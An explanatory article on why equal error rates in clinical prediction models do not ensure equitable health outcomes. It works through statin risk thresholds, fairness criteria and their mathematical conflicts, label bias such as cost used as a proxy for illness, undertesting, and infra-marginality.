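# Why Equal Error Rates Do Not Guarantee Equitable Health Outcomes in Clinical Machine Learning

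## How clinical prediction models work and what fairness and health equity mean

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a condition. Some models are short equations that a doctor can fill in on a web page. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer finds statistical patterns in past patients' records, sometimes using hundreds of thousands of pieces of information. Hospitals and clinics use both sorts to decide whom to test, whom to treat and who gets a place in a service that cannot take everyone.

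A model may work better for some groups of patients than for others. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many statistical checks for this, most of which compare some rate across groups that differ in race, sex, age or income. For example, a model passes one common check if it identifies 80% of the sick patients in every group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh et al., 2025) notes that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for such models, calls on developers to address fairness. However, *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024) cites a review of studies that used machine learning to identify conditions from electronic health records, and only 5% of them assessed fairness.

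Chakradeo and colleagues define fairness as the delivery of equitable outcomes to all patient groups. The usual checks are narrower and compare a model's predictions with recorded diagnoses or events. Most of what happens in a clinic happens between the prediction and the outcome, so patient groups can have equal error rates and still end up with large differences in health.

### From a risk score to a statin

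Statins are a convenient example. These drugs lower cholesterol and thereby the risk of heart attack and stroke. About a fifth of American adults aged 30 to 79 take one, and the rules for prescribing them based on a patient's predicted risk are public.

An American clinician considering a statin for someone with no history of heart disease starts with a set of equations called PREVENT. The clinician enters the patient's age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, body mass index, kidney function, diabetes and smoking status, and current medication. The equations produce a risk score, which is the estimated probability that the patient will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A score of 6% means that about six of every 100 similar patients are expected to have one in that time.

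To use a risk score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a patient is a candidate for treatment. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* gives the thresholds in the 2026 American guideline. At a ten-year risk of 5% or more, clinicians should start treatment. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. Below 3%, a statin is still reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose LDL cholesterol is high or whose thirty-year risk is at least 10%. Clinicians also consider facts that the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease, and can order a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries if they are still unsure.

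According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), statins did more good than harm in trials once the ten-year event rate reached 3%, which gives the thresholds a clinical rationale. Still, the choice of threshold can change the number of people recommended a statin by millions, even when their health stays the same. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to national survey data. Because PREVENT gives lower risk estimates than the equations it replaced, switching to it at the old threshold of 7.5% would have cut the number of adults taking or recommended a statin by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back about 7.4 million of them. Under the new guideline's looser tier, which includes the thirty-year criterion, the total was 20.8 million higher than under the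 matching tier of the 2018 guideline. A separate analysis in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) put the expansion at nearly 25 million.

Patients do not always receive the treatment that guidelines recommend. Diao and colleagues note that, at every level of risk, Black and Hispanic adults are less likely than White adults to be on a statin when guidelines would support it. Two patients with the same score and the same treatment threshold can therefore have different chances of being treated.

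### The care pathway as a chain

The statin example has the same steps as most uses of a prediction model:

1. Need. The patient has, or will develop, a condition that care could prevent or relieve.
2. Recorded data. Someone measures the patient and enters the result in a record.
3. Score. The model turns the record into a probability.
4. Threshold. The patient's score falls above or below the chosen line, and the patient gets a flag or does not.
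5. Clinician's decision. A doctor or nurse acts on the flag, overrides it or never sees it.
6. Care delivered. The patient gets the appointment, fills the prescription and keeps taking the drug.
7. Benefit. The treatment works for this patient, by more than it harms.

Differences between groups can arise at any of these steps, including the early ones. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) reports that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system. Models therefore have less data on these patients to learn from. The paper traces the problem back further, to the choice of which diseases get research money.

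For patients who have the condition, the later steps multiply:

share who benefit = P(flagged) × P(offered care, if flagged) × P(receives care, if offered) × P(helped, if care received)

Suppose a model flags 80% of the sick patients in each of two groups. In the first group, clinicians act on 90% of those flags, 90% of the patients offered treatment receive it, and it helps half of those who do. About 32 of every 100 sick patients benefit. In the second group, the treatment is just as effective, but clinicians act on only 80% of the flags and 60% of the patients offered treatment receive it, so about 19 of every 100 benefit. These numbers are invented, but a model that detects illness equally well in two groups can still benefit them unequally whenever the later steps of care differ.

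The formula leaves out the harm to healthy patients whom the model flags by mistake, and the sick patients whom clinicians catch without a flag. The second omission can make outcomes look worse than they are, because clinicians may make up for a weak model with extra vigilance, as *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) observes.

### Errors and parity criteria

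Most fairness checks start from a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix, which sorts patients by whether they have the condition (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0) and whether the model flagged them (D = 1) or not (D = 0).

| | Flagged (D = 1) | Not flagged (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition (Y = 1) | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Does not have it (Y = 0) | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

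A false negative is a missed case, someone who goes without preventive care or treatment. A false positive is a false alarm. It can lead to needless tests, and enough of them can lead clinicians to ignore the real warnings. Four rates come out of the table:

- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all patients
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), which is 1 minus the specificity
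- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the proportion of sick patients whom the model flags, while positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who are sick. Positive predictive value applies more directly to a clinician reading an alert, who knows that the patient was flagged but does not yet know whether the patient is sick.

A parity criterion requires one of these quantities, or a similar one, to be equal across groups. A denotes the patient's group and S denotes the risk score.

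| Criterion | What must be equal in every group | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of patients flagged | P(D = 1 ∣ A = a) |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) and P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = a) |
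| Calibration within groups | The match between score and outcome | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s, at every score s |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the terms equalized odds and equal opportunity. Other work uses fairness terms loosely. For example, demographic parity is also called statistical parity. Chakradeo and colleagues advise readers to worry less about the label than about which quantity the researchers compared.

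Each fairness criterion addresses a different clinical concern. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine an alarm that warns hospital staff when an inpatient is about to deteriorate. If it misses deterioration more often in Black patients than in others, the missed patients lose their chance of rescue, so sensitivity should be equal across groups. If a false alarm leads to a biopsy, the false positive rate matters more. If alerts are wrong more often in one group, clinicians may learn to discount them for that group, which is an argument for predictive parity. Gao and colleagues explain that demographic parity is rarely used in medicine because diseases differ in frequency between groups. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, and a model that flagged equal shares of women and men would not reflect that difference.

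A model can have calibration or predictive parity without the other, although the two look similar. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score flags patients at a threshold of 5%. If most flagged patients have scores near 20% in one group and near 6% in another, the positive predictive values will differ, even though the scores match actual risk in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes this point in general form.

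Every criterion in the table except demographic parity uses Y, which in practice is a label, the outcome available in the records. This label can be a poor proxy for illness, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to represent the need for it.

### Health equity and what to equalise

Health equity is a public health concept, defined without reference to predictive models. According to WHO's *Health equity*, equity is "the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences among groups of people", and health equity exists when everyone can attain their full potential for health. A difference in disease rates is therefore an inequity only if it is unfair and can be remedied. Equal treatment may not be enough to achieve health equity. The glossary in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* illustrates health equity with two people who are born with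 different health needs but end up equally well.

Rajkomar and colleagues connect this idea to models by separating three things that a health system might try to equalise.

Equal allocation, also called demographic parity, means that each group gets its proportionate share of the resources that a model is used to allocate. The shares are sometimes adjusted for differences in illness. In an example from University of Chicago Medicine, a hospital wants to predict which inpatients could go home soonest, so that case managers can clear obstacles to their discharge. If patients from poor or mostly African American neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, using the model will direct case managers towards richer, mostly white patients, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

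Equal performance means that the model is equally accurate for each group. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all versions of it.

Equal outcomes, in its weak form, means that using the model improves health by a similar amount in each group. The strong form also requires the existing health gap between the groups to narrow. A model that helps both groups equally meets only the weak form, because it leaves that gap unchanged.

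Rajkomar and colleagues regard equal outcomes as the most important of these aims, but concede that it is hard to know in advance whether a well-meant intervention will help or harm a particular group. A team can, however, examine performance and allocation before any patient is exposed to the model. This is a good practical reason to run parity checks, and to treat them as provisional. Equal performance may not produce equal outcomes if, for example, the treatment works less well in one group, and equal allocation can fail too. Suppose doctors have historically sent too few African American women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine the heart's arteries. A lower threshold for these women would equalise the rate at which the model triggers alerts to the catheterisation team. But the women may be no better off if clinicians dismiss the extra alerts, or if many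 of the alerts are false.

*Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018), an editorial published alongside that article, proposed a plainer test. More people should be better off with the algorithm than without it, every identifiable group should get some benefit, and gains to one group should not offset harm to another. The test does not refer to error rates. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) goes further and defends algorithms that perform better for disadvantaged groups, even though they would fail the standard parity checks. It argues that moral evaluation should not focus on whether the algorithm's decisions are fair.

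### Why the criteria conflict

In most clinical settings, developers cannot avoid these arguments by satisfying every parity criterion at once, because doing so is arithmetically impossible. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, and the groups differ only in prevalence.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
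| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False negatives | 40 | 10 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| True negatives | 720 | 855 |
| All flagged patients | 240 (24%) | 135 (13.5%) |
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it fails predictive parity because two-thirds of flagged patients in group 1 are ill, compared with fewer than one-third in group 2. It also fails demographic parity. To match group 1's flag rate, the model would have to flag 240 patients in group 2, where only 50 are ill, so at least 190 of those flags would be false.

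The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the odds of illness in the group multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. That ratio is 8 in both groups (80% divided by 10%). The odds of illness are 1 to 4 in group 1 and 1 to 19 in group 2, so the odds that a flagged patient is ill are 2 to 1 in group 1 and 8 to 19 in group 2. These odds differ only because the illness is more common in group 1.

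Chouldechova writes the same relation as an equation, with p for prevalence, PPV for positive predictive value and FPR for false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, they cannot also have the same sensitivity and false positive rate unless the model produces no false positives. Group 2 could match group 1's PPV of 67% while keeping its sensitivity of 80% only if its false positives fell from 95 to 20. Its false positive rate would then be about 2%, compared with 10% in group 1. A higher threshold for group 2 would remove some false positives, but the model would also miss more cases.

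COMPAS, a commercial score used in criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, had far more false positives among Black defendants than among white ones, and journalists at ProPublica called it biased. Its maker replied that a high score was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with that difference, a score whose high ratings are equally likely to be correct for both groups must have unequal error rates of some kind.

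*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that does not depend on a threshold. The result concerns three criteria: calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people with the condition, and an equal average score across groups for people without it. A risk score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence.

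A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means every sick patient has a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of zero. The result holds for any method of scoring, whether the estimates come from a doctor or a computer.

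How much this matters in a real clinic depends on how much prevalence differs between the groups. Gao and colleagues note that a model can meet several criteria at once if small deviations from equality are allowed, and Rajkomar and colleagues believe that satisfactory levels are achievable in practice. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. Even a prevalence gap smaller than 20% against 5% can make error rates differ widely. In a worked example from *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020), the prevalences are 20% and 30%. For positive and negative results to mean the same thing in both groups, the false positive rate has to be 20% in one group and about 39% in the other.

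### Scarce services and treatments with side effects

The fairness criteria conflict, so someone has to choose between them. Paulus and Kent argue that the choice should depend on what a high score means for the patient. They call a prediction polar if everyone would prefer to be at the same end of the scale. Predictions used to allocate organ transplants, intensive care beds or places in a disease management programme are polar because more people could benefit than can be served, so each patient would like to rank high. Predictions that lead to coercion, such as involuntary commitment or quarantine, are also polar, but everyone would like to rank low. Both kinds raise the usual questions of justice, because one patient's gain is another's loss or the patient's interest conflicts with the institution's.

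When a model predicts risk to guide statin treatment, patients and doctors want the score to be accurate rather than high. Someone at low risk gains little from the drug and may have side effects, while someone at high risk gains a good deal. Paulus and Kent call such predictions non-polar and hold that parity criteria have little bearing on them. The model needs to be unbiased in each group so that it supports good decisions there. Net benefit is a natural way to measure this because it counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by their harm.

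The distinction explains why a gap in flag rates can be alarming for a transplant list and unremarkable for a cholesterol drug. But it applies only to the decision itself. An unbiased statin score does not by itself help patients who cannot get an appointment or a prescription, and the lower statin use among Black and Hispanic adults at every level of risk arises at those later steps. The same model can also fall into both categories. Doctors use the equations that estimate kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient needs an accurate estimate, and transplant programmes use the same equations to help decide who gets priority for a kidney.

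## When the recorded outcome misstates patients' need

To check whether a model has equal sensitivity across groups, a team needs to know which patients were ill. Usually the only evidence is the label, which might be a diagnosis code, a positive test or an insurance bill. A patient whose illness was never recorded counts as healthy in both the training data and the fairness check. The model can therefore pass the check while missing these patients, who are much more common in some groups than in others.

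### Hidden cases in a fairness check

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a condition. Doctors have recorded 90 of those cases in group 1 but only 60 in group 2. A model flags 80% of the recorded cases but only 20% of the unrecorded ones, because it learned from data that labeled such patients as healthy.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 90 | 60 |
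| Recorded cases flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 72 of 90 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| True sensitivity | 74 of 100 (74%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Missed cases that the check counts | 18 | 12 |
| All missed cases | 26 | 44 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity when judged by the recorded outcomes. By that measure, it misses fewer cases in group 2 than in group 1, although it actually misses far more. Recorded prevalence is 9% in group 1 and 6% in group 2, but true prevalence is 10% in both, so a reviewer could mistake a difference in diagnosis for a difference in disease. The eight unrecorded cases that the model caught in group 2 count as false positives.

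If r is the share of a group's true cases that reach the record, then

true sensitivity = r × (sensitivity for recorded cases) + (1 − r) × (sensitivity for unrecorded cases)

When the model's sensitivity for recorded cases is the same in both groups, and so is its sensitivity for hidden cases, the true gap between the groups is the difference in r multiplied by the difference between the two sensitivities. Here that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The gap would disappear if the model caught hidden cases as often as recorded ones, which could happen if doctors missed cases at random. But people who seldom see a doctor tend to have fewer diagnoses and less of the other data a model needs to recognise their cases.

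### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A label can be complete and accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from American high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, they apply these algorithms to roughly 200 million people a year.

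In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They used its scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

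The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its cost predictions were well calibrated and about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

However, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier trials and cohort studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

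The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the paper points to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and mistrust of doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

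A demographic parity check would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, but this larger share was still too small given how ill they were. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for evaluating clinical models before use, conclude that standard parity checks could not have flagged this model. This holds when the check uses cost as the outcome. Obermeyer's team found the problem by running an ordinary calibration test against illness as well as cost. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly recommend comparing predictions with an independent measure of need.

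To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had displaced, Obermeyer's team ran a simulation. It swapped a White patient just above the enrolment line with a Black patient just below it whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the line at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new algorithm would achieve.

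There were reasons to choose cost as the label. The programme aims partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms on how well they predicted cost. But these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on primary care and home help. Health systems also want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. That assumption would remain untested even if the algorithm predicted illness instead of cost.

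### What happens when developers change the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
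|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss in the ability to find expensive patients. It also raised the share of Black patients more than the doctors' choices had. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% expected from picking patients at random within each band of the original score.

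The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Some developers have only the flawed label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that these developers can sometimes do better by giving the model less information. For example, two patients may have the same diagnoses, but one had much higher medical bills last year. Those bills help to predict next year's bills, but they may reflect easier access to care more than worse health. A model trained on cost will still rank the patient with higher bills above the other. The paper proves that, under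 certain conditions, dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome. The main condition is that, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, that input is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction, or not at all.

The paper tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model predicted future cost from 150 variables, and a simpler model predicted it from 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. In practice, a developer without data on the true outcome cannot check how an input relates to it and has to reason from knowledge of how care works.

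Model developers with several possible labels may be able to compare them using a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Its developers applied it to three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions), using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. They report that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased label.

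Even the best of those labels depends on someone having made a diagnosis. Another option is to ask the patient. In 2021, researchers did this for knee osteoarthritis, where Black patients report much more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Alternatively, the radiologists' grading system, which is based on decades-old work on white British populations, may fail to capture some of the damage.

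The researchers used knee X-rays from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each knee's reported pain score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on patients it had not seen. The pain gap between Black patients and other patients was 10.6 points on a standard scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

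Because the network used only the image, much of the unexplained pain probably has a physical source in the knee. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it was probably not just detecting race. Networks trained on diverse samples explained an average of 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample without any Black patients.

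The grade influences who is offered a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's measure of severity instead, the share of Black patients' knees that met a plausible standard for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. But no one had tested whether those patients would benefit from an operation, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The study provides strong evidence that the grade misses something relevant to pain, but weaker support for using the network's measure to decide who has surgery.

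### Patients whom nobody tested

Many labels come from tests that a clinician chose to order. Developers often label untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. For example, many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use data in which any patient without the relevant laboratory results is labeled negative.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, distinguish two kinds of unequal testing. Disparate censorship means clinicians test one group at a lower rate than another. Undertesting means they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, which can happen even when the groups' overall testing rates are equal. For example, if clinicians test 30% of each group but one group is twice as likely to be ill, that group is probably getting too few tests. The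 paper cites lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biased cardiac evaluation of women as examples of unequal testing.

Unequal testing does not always make a model perform worse for one group. If the groups have the same characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in each, the model cannot distinguish the groups and ranks patients equally well in both. Its scores may still be too low for everyone, because the labels omit cases from both groups. Chang and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ranking performance does not differ between groups if the undertested group is at lower risk. It is more worrying when the undertested group is at higher risk. A model may then underestimate that group's risk, which may lead clinicians who trust the model to order even fewer tests and leave even fewer of the group's cases in the next round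 of training data.

Excess testing also distorts labels. Paulus and Kent point out that recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are inflated in affluent communities, where people are screened more. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct still more screening to people who are already screened the most.

The obvious alternative, training the model only on patients who were tested, can go badly wrong, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They studied acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and other sudden losses of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by cardiac catheterisation, which they perform on only some patients. Some forms show up clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others may not show up at all.

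In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect. Doctors notice worrying symptoms and test 30 of those 50, but only 38 of the other 950. The disease is therefore present in 30 of the 68 tested patients (44%) but only 20 of the 932 untested patients (about 2%). A model trained only on the ECGs and results of the tested patients will predict a high risk for patients with normal ECGs.

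Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained three models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. For predicting death and other major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients, they ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, so the models tended to rank patients who had these events below those who did not.

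The two figures measure different outcomes, and a major cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. But the choice of training label made a large difference even when models were evaluated on the same outcome in the same untested patients. Models trained on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The study did not compare racial or social groups, but it is relevant to fairness because a parity check confined to tested patients could find similar error rates across groups even if the model misranked untested patients. Groups with less access to testing have a larger share of their members among the untested.

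### Missing and unreliable inputs

Poor access to care affects a model's inputs as well as its label. Uninsured patients often have thinner electronic records, and any record partly reflects how clinicians behaved. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A model that relies on such features may underestimate how sick patients are when they have received little care. Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and have produced racially biased readings.

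Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, measured the effect of one unreliable input, family history of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer within ten years.

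A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants. Reporting no family history was weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants, since some of them probably had affected relatives they did not know about. A model that ignored race gave family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

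When the researchers let the weight and the baseline risk vary by race, the model became better calibrated for both groups. The Black share of participants in the top half of predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed (the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.613), so a team that looked only at accuracy could have missed a substantial change in who would be offered screening. Other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the results held up when the researchers added income, education and insurance to the model.

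This kind of correction requires a trustworthy label. The researchers had cancer outcomes from registries, death records and follow-up surveys, so they could see that family history was less informative for Black participants. If doctors had also missed more cancers among Black participants, a model adjusted for race could have learned to underestimate their risk. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased.

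### Estimating how many cases went unrecorded

Medical records alone cannot show how many undiagnosed cases there are in each group. Thirty diagnoses among 1,000 patients could mean that doctors caught all of 30 cases or a quarter of 120. Intimate partner violence is one such underreported condition, since clinicians diagnose only about 25% of true cases, and the figure varies by race. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) notes that researchers have proved that no method can recover the prevalence of an underreported condition without further assumptions. The paper therefore estimates relative prevalence, meaning how much more common the condition is in one group than in another.

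Researchers have recently proposed several methods to correct for unequal testing, each with its own assumptions. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) weights each test result by one divided by the person's probability of being tested. Suppose a clinic tests half of one group and a fifth of another, and finds ten infections in each. Weighting turns these into estimates of 20 and 50 infections. The method requires that everyone has some chance of being tested and that the researchers have estimated that chance correctly. It also requires that infected people are no more likely to be tested than uninfected people who match them on the factors in the model.

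The last requirement is hard to meet in a hospital because doctors order tests based on what they see and hear, and much of that never enters the data. For example, a doctor may test a patient with a normal ECG because of worrying symptoms that the data don't include.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* addresses a related problem, how to estimate a model's true performance when only some patients have labels.

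*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates the error of a prediction rule trained at one hospital's intensive care unit when it is used at three others, where a patient's outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. Methods that corrected only for selective testing, or only for differences between hospitals, could misstate the rule's performance. An estimator that corrected for both together had the least bias.

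Tests also make mistakes. With π for true prevalence, and sensitivity and specificity now describing the laboratory test,

observed prevalence = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

If 1% of a group has a disease and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, about 2.9% will test positive. Perfect sensitivity would hardly change that figure, but a specificity of 99.5% would lower it to 1.4%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows in simulations that specificity matters most when a disease is rare, and sensitivity when it is common. Anyone who uses the formula to compare groups needs to know how accurate the test is in each group.

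None of these corrections work for people who had no chance of being tested. In the weighting method, their probability of being tested is zero, so their weight is infinite. Finding their cases requires new data, such as from testing or interviewing a random sample of people outside the usual route to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for any biased label. When measuring the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, developers can measure it for a smaller group and use the results to choose the model's inputs.

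## Why an accurate model has unequal error rates

Even if a team's records show exactly who had the condition and its model gives every patient the correct risk, sensitivity and the false positive rate will usually differ between groups. Both depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how good the model is.

### A perfect score and a single threshold

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and a treatment does more good than harm for anyone whose risk is at least 10%. In group A, 500 people have a risk of 5% and 500 have a risk of 30%. In group B, 500 have a risk of 5% and 500 have a risk of 15%. The model predicts each person's risk exactly and flags everyone at or above 10%.

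| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 175 | 100 |
| People flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Sick people flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Healthy people flagged | 350 | 425 |
| Sensitivity | 150 of 175 (86%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| False positive rate | 350 of 825 (42%) | 425 of 900 (47%) |

Both rates are worse for group B, so the model fails equalized odds. Yet everyone gets the decision that is best for them, given their risk. The model misses 25 cases in each group, all among people at 5% risk. The missed cases make up a larger share of group B's cases only because group B has fewer cases in total.

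To raise group B's sensitivity to 86%, the team would have to flag about 11 more sick people. Everyone still unflagged is at 5% risk, so the team would have to treat about 214 more people to reach those 11, and about 204 of them would be healthy. A 10% threshold means accepting nine needless treatments for each sick person treated, but this change would require 19. It would also raise group B's false positive rate to 70%. The team could instead lower group A's sensitivity to 75% by withholding treatment from about 63 people whose risk is 30%.

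Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, meaning the standard a person has to meet. Error rates also count people far from the margin, so they can change when the standard does not. If the clinic began assessing another 1,000 people from group B, all at 5% risk, the same people would get the treatment as before, but the group's false positive rate would fall from 47% to 23% and its sensitivity from 75% to 50%.

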